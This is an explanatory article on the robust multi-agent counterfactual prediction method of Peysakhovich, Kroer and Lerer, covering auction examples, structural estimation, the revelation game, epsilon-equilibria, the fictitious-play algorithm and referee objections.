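# Robust multi-agent counterfactual prediction: the method of Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer

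## Predicting what participants will do when the rules change

Robust multi-agent counterfactual prediction (RMAC) is a method for estimating how the outcome of a market, or any other system with strategic participants, would change if its rules changed. An analyst supplies a log of what participants did under the existing rules, and the method returns a range for a quantity such as a seller's revenue, instead of a single forecast. Alexander Peysakhovich, Christian Kroer and Adam Lerer, then at Facebook, introduced it in *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction*, which appeared on arXiv in April 2019 and at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that December.

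The problem belongs to mechanism design, the part of economics that designs rules under which self-interested people reach good collective results. In the standard example, a platform sells online ad space by first-price sealed-bid auction. Bidders submit secret bids at the same time, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. The platform is considering switching to a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. It also wants to set a reserve price, a floor below which no bid can win. If only one bid clears the floor, the winner pays the reserve. The platform has years of first-price bids and wants to know what it would earn under the new format.

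Replaying the old bids under the new rules gives bad predictions. Suppose two bidders each value the ad slot at somewhere between 0 and 1, and neither ever bids above 0.5 under first-price rules. Replaying those bids in a second-price auction with a reserve just above 0.5 predicts no sales. Real bidders would raise their bids, because a second-price winner does not pay their own bid and so gains nothing by keeping it low. Each bidder's best action depends on the rules and on what the other bidders do, and changing the format changes both.

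Hidden information makes prediction even harder. To predict how someone would bid in the new auction, the platform needs to know what the slot is worth to them, but the log contains only bids. A bid of 0.3 might come from a bidder who values the slot at 0.6 and expects weak competition, or from one who values it at 0.35 and expects strong competition.

### Games, types and equilibrium

A game here consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each player once everyone has acted. In a first-price auction, the actions are bids, the winner's payoff is the value of the item minus the bid, and a loser's payoff is zero. Peysakhovich and colleagues write G for the original game, in which the logged actions took place, and G′ for the new game, whose effects the analyst wants to predict. Moving from G to G′ changes the available actions and the payoffs but not the players' types.

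A player's type is their private information and preferences. In the auction, it is the value a bidder puts on the item. Each player draws a type independently from the same distribution, which the analyst does not know. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every type, for example "bid half of what the item is worth to you".

In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy picks the action with the highest expected payoff for each type they might have, given the other players' strategies. If σ is the strategy, θ the type and u the payoff, then E[u(σ(θ), θ)] ≥ E[u(a, θ)] for every other action a, where E is the expectation over the opponents' types and the actions that follow from them. The two-bidder auction has a simple equilibrium when values are uniform on [0,1], meaning every value in that interval is equally likely. If your opponent bids half their value, their bids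 are uniform between 0 and 0.5, so a bid of b in that range wins with probability 2b. With a value of v, your expected payoff is 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2. Bidding half your value is therefore the best reply to an opponent who does the same, so it is an equilibrium for both bidders to do this.

Because that definition refers to an average, a bidder can play their equilibrium strategy and still regret a particular bid. For example, a bidder with a value of 0.6 who bids 0.3 and loses to a bid of 0.31 will wish they had bid more, but they had to choose before they knew the rival bid.

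Regret measures how far an action's payoff falls short of the best one available. For a bidder with a value of 0.6, the best bid is 0.3, which earns 0.18 on average. A bid of 0.4 wins more often but at a lower profit, and earns 0.16 on average, so its regret is 0.02. In an epsilon-equilibrium, no participant could gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by acting differently. The analyst subtracts epsilon from the right-hand side of the inequality above. With epsilon at 0.02, a bidder with a value of 0.6 may bid anything from 0.2 to 0.4 against an opponent who bids half their value. When payoffs are in dollars, epsilon is the most money the analyst allows each participant to forgo.

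### Structural estimation

Economists usually answer the platform's question with structural estimation. They assume that the logged actions come from an equilibrium, infer participants' types from those actions, and then solve for the equilibrium of the new game. Machine-learning researchers use a similar method, inverse reinforcement learning, to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour.

In the two-bidder auction the analyst begins with the spread of logged bids, since this is the competition that each bidder faced. Athey and Haile, in *Empirical Models of Auctions*, a survey of the field, count this among the ideas behind much of its progress: an equilibrium looks like a hard problem in which everything depends on everything else, but each player in it is only choosing a best reply to a distribution of rival play, and that distribution is often there in the data. Let G(b) now stand for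 the share of bids below b and g(b) for their density at b. A bidder who chose b optimally must have had the value

v = b + G(b)/g(b).

If the logged bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, then G(b) = 2b and g(b) = 2, so v = 2b. A bid of 0.3 therefore implies a value of 0.6, and the inferred values are uniform on [0,1].

The analyst uses those values to predict bids in the new auction. In a second-price auction, your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay if you do, so no bid does better than your true value. With a reserve of 0.5, both values fall below the reserve a quarter of the time, and the slot goes unsold. Half the time, exactly one bidder clears the reserve and pays 0.5. In the remaining quarter, both clear it and the winner pays the lower of the two values, which averages two-thirds. Expected revenue is about 0.42 per auction, compared with 0.33 under the old rules,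 so the analyst recommends the switch.

Analysts have made this kind of prediction with real auctions. Athey and Haile describe a study of US timber sales in which Susan Athey, Jonathan Levin and Enrique Seira estimated bidders' values from first-price auctions, then used them to predict how competitive bidders would behave in ascending auctions, where the price rises until one bidder is left. In several national forests, the preliminary estimates showed that bidders in the ascending auctions bid less aggressively than predicted. Competitive theory explained only part of the revenue gap between the two formats, so something else, such as collusion, had to explain the rest.

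### Four assumptions, and how they fail

Peysakhovich and colleagues list four conditions that structural estimation needs. One is equilibrium in both games, meaning that the logged actions come from a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the original game and that play will settle into one under the new rules. Experiments give reasons to doubt this, since people's mistakes and biases can persist even when they have ample chance to learn. The assumption also fails if the log comes from a period when participants were still adjusting. Toulis and Parkes (2015), in *Long-term causal effects via behavioral game theory*, point out that a higher reserve price might raise revenue at first and then reduce it, as bidders adjust their bids or leave for another platform.

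Point identification requires that only one distribution of types could have produced the observed actions. It fails if the platform already runs a second-price auction with a reserve of 0.5. Bidders who value the slot at less than 0.5 earn nothing from any bid below the reserve, so they may as well bid 0.1 as 0.4, and their bids don't reveal their values. This matters little if the platform plans to raise the reserve, but it needs those values to predict what will happen if it lowers the reserve.

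The new game must also have a unique equilibrium, or the analyst cannot tell which one to predict. Strictly speaking, even a plain second-price auction fails this condition. If one bidder always bids 1 and the other always bids 0, neither can gain by changing, and the seller earns nothing, whereas truthful bidding would earn 0.33. Theorists normally exclude such equilibria because bidding 1 for an item worth 0.6 never does better than bidding 0.6 and sometimes does worse. But Athey and Haile note that several equilibria still remain in ascending auctions with common values, where each bidder has information about what the item is worth to all of them, such as its own survey of the same oil field.

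Finally, the analyst's model must specify payoffs correctly. Most auction models assume bidders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average profit. Suppose the two bidders are instead cautious and value a profit at its square root. In equilibrium they bid two-thirds of their value, because they will give up some profit for a better chance of winning. A bid of 0.3 then comes from a value of 0.45, but an analyst who assumes risk neutrality applies the same formula as before and infers 0.6. The analyst forecasts revenue of about 0.54 from the new auction, when the true figure is still 0.42.

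More data will not correct that forecast. Going from a thousand logged bids to a million nearly eliminates statistical error, the uncertainty that comes from seeing a limited sample, but the forecast only settles more firmly on 0.54. A standard error measures sampling noise assuming the model is right, so it can be tiny while the prediction is badly off. RMAC addresses the error that arises when an analyst uses a model that Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer call "precisely incorrect but approximately true". It replaces exact equilibrium with epsilon-equilibrium, using an imaginary game called the revelation game, and reports the lowest and highest predictions that remain possible.

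### Earlier approaches

Econometricians were reporting ranges instead of single estimates before this method existed. They call the approach partial identification, and Charles Manski did much to develop it. Suppose 100 households receive a survey, 80 reply, and 60 of those answer yes. Without any assumption about the 20 that did not reply, the share of all households that would say yes lies between 60% and 80%. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about those 20 households, and the reader can then judge whether that assumption is worth making.

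Haile and Tamer (2003) applied this approach to ascending auctions in *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions*. In the standard model, each bidder holds down a button while the price climbs and lets go when it reaches their value. In real auctions, people call out bids, jump several steps at once or stay silent, so a bidder's last bid need not be close to their value. Haile and Tamer therefore assumed only that nobody bids more than they are willing to pay, and that nobody lets a rival win at a price they would have beaten. If a bidder stops at $70 and the item sells to someone else for $100, the loser's value lies between $70 and roughly $100. Combining such bounds from many auctions gives upper and lower limits on the distribution of values.

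The band shrinks to the correct distribution if the button model is true, but an analyst who relies on that model can get estimates outside the band when bidding departs from it in seemingly small ways. A band can also be enough to answer a practical question. According to Athey and Haile's summary, reserve prices in US Forest Service timber auctions were probably well below their best level, but raising them would have added little revenue. *Incomplete English Auction Models with Heterogeneity* (Chesher and Rosen, 2017) later kept the two bidding assumptions but dropped the requirement that bidders' values be private and independent.

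Peysakhovich and colleagues saw a drawback in having to derive such bounds by hand for each type of auction, and wanted a procedure that would work for any pair of games. They also noted that structural studies of particular markets report statistical uncertainty but give no way to check how much a conclusion depends on the assumptions.

Two other lines of work start from experiments on live systems. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, studied the auctions that place advertisements on the search engine Bing. They multiplied the reserve prices by a random factor on each page and recorded 22 million result pages over five weeks. They then reweighted the pages, giving more weight to those whose factor would have been more likely under the policy they wanted to evaluate. The estimates closely matched the results from a separate slice of traffic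 where they had cut reserves by about 18%. Their confidence intervals separate two sources of uncertainty. Collecting more pages reduces the error due to sample size, but only a different experiment can reduce the error due to reserve levels that the randomisation seldom reached.

These estimates do not account for strategic responses, however. Bottou and colleagues asked what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". To account for advertisers' reactions, they assumed rational advertisers at a unique Nash equilibrium, estimated what a click is worth to each of them, and calculated how bids would shift after a very small change to the scoring of ads. The calculation fails for advertisers whose ads seldom appear, and it gives only a lower limit on click values for those who bid extremely high. It also does not apply to a change of auction format, which is too large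 a change.

Toulis and Parkes wanted to estimate the long-run effect of a new policy from a short test in which only some participants face the new rules. They did not assume that the observed play was already in equilibrium. In their model of behaviour, some people choose at random, some respond to opponents who choose at random, and some respond to those responders. A second model describes how this mix changes over time. They tested the method on data from an old laboratory experiment in which 40 people played one of two versions of a five-action game. They held back the final period and predicted the difference in revenue between the versions under 25 invented fee schedules. The mean squared error was 0.045, against 0.185 for a plain comparison of the latest observed results and 0.361 for difference-in-differences, a standard method that compares changes over time in the two groups. The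 test was small, and Toulis and Parkes call their use of the data slightly artificial. Their proof that the method converges on the right answer assumes that both models are known.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (2019), a referee asked how RMAC differs in practice from the work of Bottou and colleagues and of Toulis and Parkes, since all three papers put bands around the effect of a policy change. Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer replied that both earlier papers make their own versions of the four assumptions, while RMAC aims to relax them. This accurately describes Toulis and Parkes, who replace equilibrium with a behavioural model that must itself be correct, and Bottou and colleagues' equilibrium calculation for Bing. It fits Bottou and colleagues' reweighting estimates less well, because these hold bidders' behaviour fixed and so need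 no model of what bidders want.

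## Turning logged actions into a range of predictions

Structural estimation has two stages, inferring types and predicting new behaviour. Peysakhovich and colleagues combine them in the revelation game, an imaginary game used only for calculation, whose equilibrium is the forecast. The advantage of this game is that an analyst can loosen the equilibrium condition and see how far the forecast moves. The researchers credit the computer scientist Jason Hartline with pointing out that the optimisation problem in their earlier drafts amounted to finding an equilibrium.

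### A player for each logged action

The revelation game has one player for every action in the log. These players are called data-players to distinguish them from the real participants. The data-player for a logged bid of 0.3 reports a type, which is a guess at what the item was worth to the bidder, and an action for that bidder in the new game. It cannot change the logged bid.

A first regret measures how badly the reported type explains the logged action. Let dⱼ be the logged action of data-player j, θ̂ⱼ the reported type, and D₋ⱼ the other participants' logged actions. The regret in the original game is

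Regretᴳ = maxₐ E[uᴳ(a, θ̂ⱼ, D₋ⱼ)] − E[uᴳ(dⱼ, θ̂ⱼ, D₋ⱼ)].

The first term is the most that someone of the reported type could have expected to earn against the competition in the log. The second is what they could expect to earn from the action they took. In the two-bidder first-price auction, the logged bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. A bidder with value v does best by bidding v/2, which earns v²/2 on average, while a bid of 0.3 earns 0.6(v − 0.3). The difference, (v − 0.6)²/2, is zero if the data-player reports 0.6, the value that structural estimation infers, and 0.005 if the report is 0.5 or 0.7.

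A second regret measures how far the reported action âⱼ falls short of the best one in the new game, given the reported type and the actions â₋ⱼ that the other data-players report:

Regretᴳ′ = maxₐ E[uᴳ′(a, θ̂ⱼ, â₋ⱼ)] − E[uᴳ′(âⱼ, θ̂ⱼ, â₋ⱼ)].

Suppose the new game is a second-price auction with no reserve, and the other reported bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Someone who values the item at v and bids a has a regret of (v − a)²/2. A data-player could minimise the first regret without considering the other data-players, since it depends only on the log and the reported type, but the second regret depends on everyone else's reports, which makes this a game.

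Each data-player tries to minimise its loss, which is the larger of the two regrets. A low loss therefore requires both a type that explains the old action and a new action that suits that type.

### The exact solution

By Theorem 1, if the first three assumptions hold (equilibrium, point identification and a unique equilibrium in the new game), the revelation game has exactly one Bayesian Nash equilibrium. In that equilibrium, every data-player reports their true type and the action that type takes in the new game's equilibrium, so solving the revelation game gives the same answer as structural estimation. Peysakhovich and colleagues include a short proof in the April 2019 version. The proof relies on the loss being made of regrets, not the original payoffs.

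Regret is never negative, so the lowest possible loss is zero. Every data-player can reach it by reporting its true type and that type's best reply to the other data-players. The true type has zero regret in the original game because the logged actions came from an equilibrium, and the best reply gives it zero regret in the new game. Every loss is therefore zero in any equilibrium of the revelation game.

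Suppose some data-players of type θ report a different type, θ′. Since their loss is zero, their logged actions must also be optimal for θ′. An analyst could then relabel those participants and obtain a second distribution of types whose equilibrium produces the same log, which contradicts point identification. So the reported types must follow the true distribution. The reported actions have zero regret given those types, so they form an equilibrium of the new game, which by assumption has only one. This argument establishes only the distribution of types, not each participant's type, but that is enough to forecast average revenue.

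### Allowing some regret

To make the forecast robust, Peysakhovich and colleagues accept any epsilon-equilibrium of the revelation game. If each data-player can achieve zero loss, its loss in such an equilibrium is at most epsilon. The loss is the larger of the two regrets, so neither regret can exceed epsilon.

A nonzero epsilon turns one prediction into a range in two steps. With epsilon at 0.005, a logged bid of 0.3 fits any value from 0.5 to 0.7, instead of only 0.6. In the new second-price auction, a bidder with a value of 0.5 may bid anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and one with a value of 0.7 anything from 0.6 to 0.8. The logged bid of 0.3 is therefore compatible with new bids from 0.4 to 0.8, as long as the other bids stay evenly spread. In the full calculation, the other reports also move, which changes everyone's regret.

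The analyst chooses an evaluation function V(θ, a), such as revenue, welfare or fairness. Let V(σ) be its expected value when the data-players follow the strategies σ. The pessimistic prediction is

inf V(σ), over all epsilon-equilibria σ of the revelation game,

and the optimistic prediction replaces inf, the greatest lower limit, with sup, the least upper limit. These two numbers are the RMAC bounds. They come without probabilities, so an analyst has no reason to treat the middle of the range as more likely than the ends. The lower bound on revenue describes a rather special population, in which people bid too much under the old rules and would bid too little under the new ones.

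### What epsilon means

If payoffs are in dollars, an epsilon of 0.5 lets each participant forgo an average of up to 50 cents per auction, so an advertiser who enters 1,000 auctions a day could forgo up to $500 a day.

The same allowance can restrict some participants much more than others. In the first-price example, a bidder with a value of 0.1 can expect to earn at most 0.005, so an epsilon of 0.005 allows any bid from zero to their full value. A bidder with a value of 1 can expect to earn 0.5, and may give up only 1% of that.

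Epsilon can also stand for errors in the analyst's model of payoffs. Let u be the true payoffs and uₘ the modelled ones, and suppose they never differ by more than ε/2, whatever the type and the actions. If a* is a participant's best action under the true payoffs, then for any other action a, with all payoffs in expectation,

uₘ(a*) ≥ u(a*) − ε/2 ≥ u(a) − ε/2 ≥ uₘ(a) − ε.

Participants who make no mistakes will therefore seem to the analyst to have regret of at most epsilon. This holds in both games, so the true equilibrium lies inside the epsilon set and the true value of V lies between the bounds.

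Before RMAC, Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002) used this argument in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* to recommend epsilon-equilibrium to analysts who are unsure of the payoffs and do not want to miss any equilibrium of the real game. Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012), in *Epsilon-equilibria of perturbed games*, prove a related result for Bayesian games, in which players have hidden types. If a sequence of slightly altered games approaches a Bayesian game, then each equilibrium of that game is the limit of epsilon-equilibria of the altered games.

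The converse is false, because some epsilon-equilibria are not exact equilibria of any game with nearly the same payoffs. In a small example from Mailath and colleagues, one of a player's two actions always gives a payoff 1 higher than the other. Choosing the worse action with probability epsilon lowers the player's average payoff by only epsilon, so an epsilon-equilibrium allows it. But if epsilon is small, that action is still worse after changing each payoff by epsilon/2, so the player would never choose it in an exact equilibrium. RMAC bounds can therefore include outcomes that no payoff error of the assumed size would produce, and they may be too wide if the analyst is worried only about wrong payoffs.

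Choosing epsilon from the largest possible payoff error can also be very conservative. The cautious bidders in the earlier example value a profit at its square root, but the analyst assumes they are risk-neutral. For profits between 0 and 1, the square root exceeds the profit by up to 0.25, so the general result requires an epsilon of 0.5. Shifting the payoff scale reduces this to 0.25, which is still large.

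The regret in this example is much smaller. A cautious bidder with a value of 1 bids two-thirds, always wins and makes a profit of 0.333. A bid of 0.5 would win three-quarters of the time and earn 0.375 on average. The bidder's regret is the difference, 0.042, and bidders with any other value have less. In the new auction these bidders bid their true values and have no regret. An epsilon of 0.042 is therefore enough for the bounds to contain the true revenue, but it also makes a logged bid of 0.3 consistent with any value from about 0.27 to 0.93.

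### Objections to the construction

A NeurIPS referee asked Peysakhovich and colleagues why the loss takes the larger of the two regrets rather than, say, a weighted average. They replied that they wanted to allow an epsilon-equilibrium in each game, whereas a sum would make the two games share one allowance. A sum also gives a narrower range. When the larger regret is capped at 0.005, the logged bid of 0.3 is compatible with new bids from 0.4 to 0.8. Capping the sum at 0.005 reduces this to about 0.46 to 0.74. A sum would suit an analyst who thinks that people who bid badly in one auction will bid well in the other, but there is usually little reason to expect this.

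The same referee asked why this was the right relaxation, since many sets of types and actions shrink to a single point when the standard assumptions hold. Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer agreed that there were alternatives but argued that theirs suits mechanism design. Designers program the rules and so know them exactly, they said, but have only a rough model of the participants.

In *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, an alternative from the same month, Christensen and Connault (2019) keep the equilibrium conditions and vary the assumed distribution of what the analyst cannot observe, such as random shocks to firms' profits. Economists often choose this distribution for convenience, then use it both to estimate the model and to predict a policy's effect. Christensen and Connault consider every distribution within a set statistical distance of the assumed one and report the smallest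 and largest resulting predictions. As the distance grows, the range approaches the one the model implies with no assumption about the distribution's shape.

Christensen and Connault's approach would not help with the cautious bidders. In a first-price auction, the equilibrium condition already determines the distribution of values from the bids, which leaves nothing to vary, so the forecast would stay wrong. RMAC can cover that error because it loosens the equilibrium condition. However, Christensen and Connault address models in which the data do not reveal the distribution, and they can calculate their range with a small convex program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve reliably.

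The referee also disputed which assumptions epsilon relaxes. Peysakhovich and colleagues had written that it relaxes all four, but relaxing point identification and uniqueness does not require it. An analyst can list all the types that fit the logged actions, or all the equilibria of the new game, with epsilon at zero. The referee suggested claiming only that RMAC is compatible with failures of those two assumptions, and also doubted that it covers wrong payoffs, since "misspecification can be really bad".

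The three largely agreed with the referee about the first three assumptions and answered the doubt about payoffs with the ε/2 result. That result covers only small errors, so it doesn't answer the referee's point about large ones. The paper's main text still presents epsilon as relaxing all four assumptions. More accurately, epsilon relaxes equilibrium and, within limits, correct payoffs, while searching for the lowest and highest values deals with the other two.

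The referee compared choosing the size of epsilon to sensitivity analysis in causal inference, where researchers ask how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to overturn a finding, and judge this against the influences they have measured. Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer replied that payoffs often have natural units, as in the 50-cent example. Units make epsilon easier to interpret, but an analyst still needs to judge whether 5 cents or 50 is realistic. Epsilon is also a single number, so it does not separate participants' mistakes from the analyst's.

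An analyst can calculate the bounds for several values of epsilon instead of choosing one in advance. The platform deciding whether to change its auction can find the smallest epsilon at which the lower bound falls to current revenue, then judge whether its bidders might plausibly forgo a gain that large.

The referee also wanted a more direct test that would simulate participants with known faults, translate those faults into an epsilon, and check that the bounds contain the true outcome. Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer replied by pointing to their school-choice experiment, where the same actions could come from strategic students or from naive, truthful ones. After reading the reply, the referee still thought the paper should include such a simulation.

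Two of the three referees found the revelation game hard to follow. One could not tell whether the data came from a single game or several, or whether they included types, and noted that the symbol for a logged action was undefined. Peysakhovich and colleagues clarified that each data point is one participant's action in one game and that types are never observed. That referee remained unconvinced, but the paper was accepted on the understanding that they would make the proposed corrections. The April 2019 version also has a sign error in its definition of epsilon-equilibrium, which adds epsilon to the payoff from deviating instead of subtracting it.

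### Large and systematic mistakes

RMAC allows mistakes in any direction, provided they lower an agent's payoff only slightly. In the conclusion to the April 2019 version, Peysakhovich and colleagues acknowledge that human errors are often systematic and can cause large losses, and they propose adding models from behavioural economics. The conclusion of the NeurIPS version omits this point.

Peysakhovich had already studied a case of this kind with Fudenberg. In *Recency, Records and Recaps*, 190 people made offers to a computerised seller over 30 rounds. The object was worth between 0 and 10 points to the seller, who accepted any offer that covered this value. It was worth a fixed amount more to the buyer, who did not know the seller's value. When it was worth 6 points more, the best offer was 6, and offers in the last ten rounds averaged 6.02. When it was worth 3 points more, the best offer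 was 3, but offers averaged 5.15. In this version, participants earned about 10% of what the best offer would have earned, and their average offer had stopped improving.

Regret under the old rules can be a poor guide to regret under the new ones. Suppose an analyst had data only from the 6-point version and wanted to predict offers in the 3-point version. The average offer would look almost perfect, so the analyst might choose a small epsilon. The best offer in the 3-point version earns 0.45 points a round, and even an epsilon of 0.05, a ninth of that, allows only offers between 2 and 4. The predicted range would therefore miss the actual average.

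The way participants receive information also affects their offers. In a later experiment with the 3-point version, Fudenberg and Peysakhovich had each offer apply to ten sellers at once. Participants who saw the details of all ten results still offered 5.22 on average in the last ten rounds, while those who saw only averages offered 4.02. The payoffs were the same for both groups, so a model containing only payoffs and a fixed epsilon would give the same range of predictions for both.

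## Computing the range and testing it in three kinds of market

The RMAC bounds are the lowest and highest values of V among all the epsilon-equilibria of the revelation game. Peysakhovich and colleagues prove that finding these bounds is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast method. They therefore use an approximate algorithm, and their results on auctions, school places and group decisions depend on how well it works.

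### Why exact bounds are out of reach

The proof turns a problem already known to be hard into an RMAC problem. The hard problem is to find a game's Nash equilibrium with the highest welfare, or total payoff. In the RMAC version, this game is the new game, and each of its participants becomes one data-player. The original game is chosen so that each logged action fits only one type, the one with that participant's payoffs. Epsilon is zero and V is welfare. The optimistic prediction is then the welfare of the best equilibrium, so anyone who could always calculate RMAC bounds quickly could also solve the hard problem quickly.

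Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, showed that this problem is NP-hard even with two players. They translate a logical formula into a game. If some assignment of true and false to its variables satisfies the formula, the game has an equilibrium in which each player gets 1. Otherwise, both players get 0 in the only equilibrium. Finding the best equilibrium therefore settles whether the formula can be satisfied, which is a standard hard problem. Dropping V does not help in general, because they also showed that it is NP-hard to tell whether a Bayesian game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

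An analyst can still solve very small cases exactly. When the new game has two players, Peysakhovich and colleagues write the problem as a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program has a yes-or-no variable for each pairing of a data-player with a type, and another for each pairing of a type with an action. Its constraints keep regret within epsilon for every action that a type uses. The analyst can delete in advance any type for which a logged action would have too much regret, since that regret depends only on the log.

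A NeurIPS referee asked how far the approximate algorithm falls short of the exact solution. Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer replied that the exact program becomes infeasible beyond 10 to 20 data points because the number of yes-or-no variables grows with the square of the number of logged actions. They thought results on such small logs would reveal little about realistic ones, and offered no comparison.

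### Revelation game fictitious play

The approximate algorithm, revelation game fictitious play (RFP), adapts fictitious play, a procedure that George Brown introduced in 1951. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the average of what the others have done so far. In RFP, each data-player instead considers all replies with a loss of at most epsilon and chooses the one that makes V lowest or highest. The analyst runs RFP once for the lower bound and once for the upper bound.

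In the two-bidder first-price auction, one data-player's logged bid was 0.3. Suppose the new game is a second-price auction, V is revenue and epsilon is 0.005. RFP starts by giving every data-player a random type and a random new bid, so the new bids cover the range from 0 to 1 fairly evenly. It then lists the pairs of type and new bid that keep the loss of the data-player who bid 0.3 within 0.005. As before, these pairs have a type from 0.5 to 0.7 and a bid within 0.1 of the type. A pessimistic run picks the pair with the lowest revenue, a type of 0.5 and a bid of 0.4, while an optimistic run picks a type of 0.7 and a bid of 0.8.

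The other data-players choose in the same way, and RFP adds their choices to the history. In a pessimistic run, most of them will have chosen low bids. This changes the regret of every possible bid, so RFP makes new lists for the next round. It continues until the averages over the whole history stop changing. When epsilon is zero, RFP picks at random among equally good replies, regardless of their effect on V.

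If RFP converges, the result is an epsilon-equilibrium of the revelation game and a local optimum (Theorem 3). In a pessimistic run, no single data-player could then lower V by switching to another reply with a loss strictly below epsilon, but several switching together might. Suppose the new game has two equilibria, one with revenue of 10 and one with revenue of 20. A pessimistic run that starts near the second can stop there and give 20 as the lowest possible revenue. Such errors make the range too narrow, so the forecast looks more robust than it is.

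Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer told the referees that different starting points had given identical results in their auction and social-choice experiments, but they did not mention school choice. The identical results suggest, but do not prove, that the auction and social-choice problems have no competing local optima.

The theorem also does not guarantee that RFP converges. Fictitious play always approaches equilibrium in some classes of game, such as two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but it can cycle in others. Heymann (2026), in *On the Role of Tie-Breaking Rules in the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, found a cycle in a first-price auction with two bidders. Each bidder values the item at 1 with probability one-third and at 0 otherwise, and can bid 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. When a coin toss settles ties, play moves away from the symmetric equilibrium and ends up circling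 it. When types are known and epsilon is zero, RFP is fictitious play in the new game, so an analyst using RFP to predict this auction could run into the same cycle.

Heymann restores convergence by giving both bidders nothing when they tie. This rule would be strange in a real auction, but if the possible bids are close together, the result is often nearly an equilibrium of the original auction. Heymann and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria*, used the same rule and got close to equilibrium in every auction they tried, including 20 randomly generated ones. They do not claim that the rule always works.

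Convergence can also be too slow to be useful. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, construct two-player zero-sum games in which the error after t rounds shrinks only as fast as t^(−1/k), for any whole number k ≥ 2. When k is 4, cutting the error to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) describes zero-sum games in which play approaches the set of equilibria but never settles on one. Theorem 3 assumes that play settles on a point, so it would not cover a run of RFP that behaved like this.

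*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar algorithm to look for bad outcomes when AI models bid for the right to answer users' prompts. Each bidder responds to the others with the strategy that most reduces welfare while still earning at least 95% of the best available payoff. This percentage allowance scales with each bidder's stakes, whereas RMAC's epsilon is the same amount for everyone. Trivedi and colleagues also run the algorithm without the push towards low welfare. If the pessimistic run ends with higher welfare than the ordinary one, they conclude that the algorithm has not settled and discard the market. In one experiment, they discarded up to 9% of markets this way. Users of RFP could run a similar check.

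### Auctions

Peysakhovich and colleagues simulated all the data in their experiments, using exact equilibria of the analyst's own model. The experiments can therefore show how wide the bounds are, but not whether the bounds would contain the outcome of a real rule change.

For the auction experiment, Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer drew 1,000 bidder values uniformly between 0 and 1 and set each bid to half the bidder's value, which is the equilibrium bid in a first-price auction with two bidders. They then predicted revenue in second-price auctions with various reserve prices and in first-price auctions with two to five bidders, setting epsilon to 0, 0.001 and 0.01. Even at these small values, the bounds were much wider than the statistical error.

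A rough calculation for a second-price auction with no reserve, where true revenue is 1/3, shows why. As before, an error of Δ in the inferred value or in the new bid produces a regret of Δ²/2. An epsilon of 0.01 therefore allows inferred values to be 0.14 too low and bids to fall by another 0.14. If every bid falls by 0.28, revenue drops from 0.33 to about 0.05, or to about 0.12 if bids cannot go below zero. If every bid instead rises by 0.28, with values and bids capped at 1, revenue rises to about 0.61. These figures are hand approximations, not RFP results, and they ignore how the shift in rivals' bids changes each bidder's regret.

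With epsilon at 0.001, the same method gives a range of about 0.25 to 0.42. Cutting epsilon to a tenth makes the range about a third as wide, because the shifts grow with the square root of epsilon. The standard error from 1,000 logged bids is only about 0.01.

Peysakhovich and colleagues describe an epsilon of 0.01 as a 4% error because they take the winner's average payoff to be 0.25. But winners' values average 2/3 and they bid half their value, so their average payoff is 1/3, and 0.01 is 3% of that. A bidder's average payoff, counting the auctions they lose, is 1/6, and 0.01 is 6% of that. Either way, the mistakes are small and the resulting range is wide.

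The range is wide enough to affect the platform's decision in the earlier example. The platform expects to earn 0.42 from a second-price auction with a reserve of 0.5, compared with 0.33 now. By a similar approximation, the lower bound falls to the current 0.33 when epsilon is roughly 0.004, or 2.4% of a bidder's average payoff. Inferred values can then be 0.09 too low, so only about 40% of bidders, rather than half, clear the reserve, and those who do may bid closer to it.

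One of the first-price predictions is for the two-bidder auction that produced the data, so nothing changes in that case. The auction's revenue is already in the log, but RMAC still gives a range when epsilon is above zero, because data-players may choose bids that differ from their logged ones. An analyst who expects bidders to keep bidding as they did under unchanged rules would find this range too wide.

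The upper bound also depends on which values the analyst allows. In a footnote to the April 2019 version, Peysakhovich and colleagues report that this choice "mattered very much" and that a higher limit let some inferred values rise far above 1. This happens because a bidder who bids 0.5 in the original auction always wins, so that bid is as consistent with valuing the item at 10 as at 1. With epsilon at 0.01, even a bid of 0.49, which implies a value of 0.98 in equilibrium, is consistent with values as high as 1.49. The limit of 1 in the experiment was correct, but an analyst with real data would have to choose a limit.

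### Changing a reserve price

In the April 2019 version, Peysakhovich and colleagues also tested the earlier example where point identification fails, a second-price auction with a reserve of 0.5, in which bids below the reserve do not reveal bidders' values. They found wide bounds on revenue for lower reserves and narrower bounds for higher reserves.

The difference appears even with epsilon at zero. Suppose the platform removes the reserve and everyone bids their true value. If all the bidders with unknown values value the item at 0, revenue is 1/4 × 2/3, or about 0.17, because the seller earns something only when both bidders value the item above 0.5. If they all value it at just under 0.5, revenue is about 0.54. The true figure is 0.33. If the platform instead raises the reserve to 0.6, the unknown bidders still can't win, so their values don't affect the forecast of 0.41.

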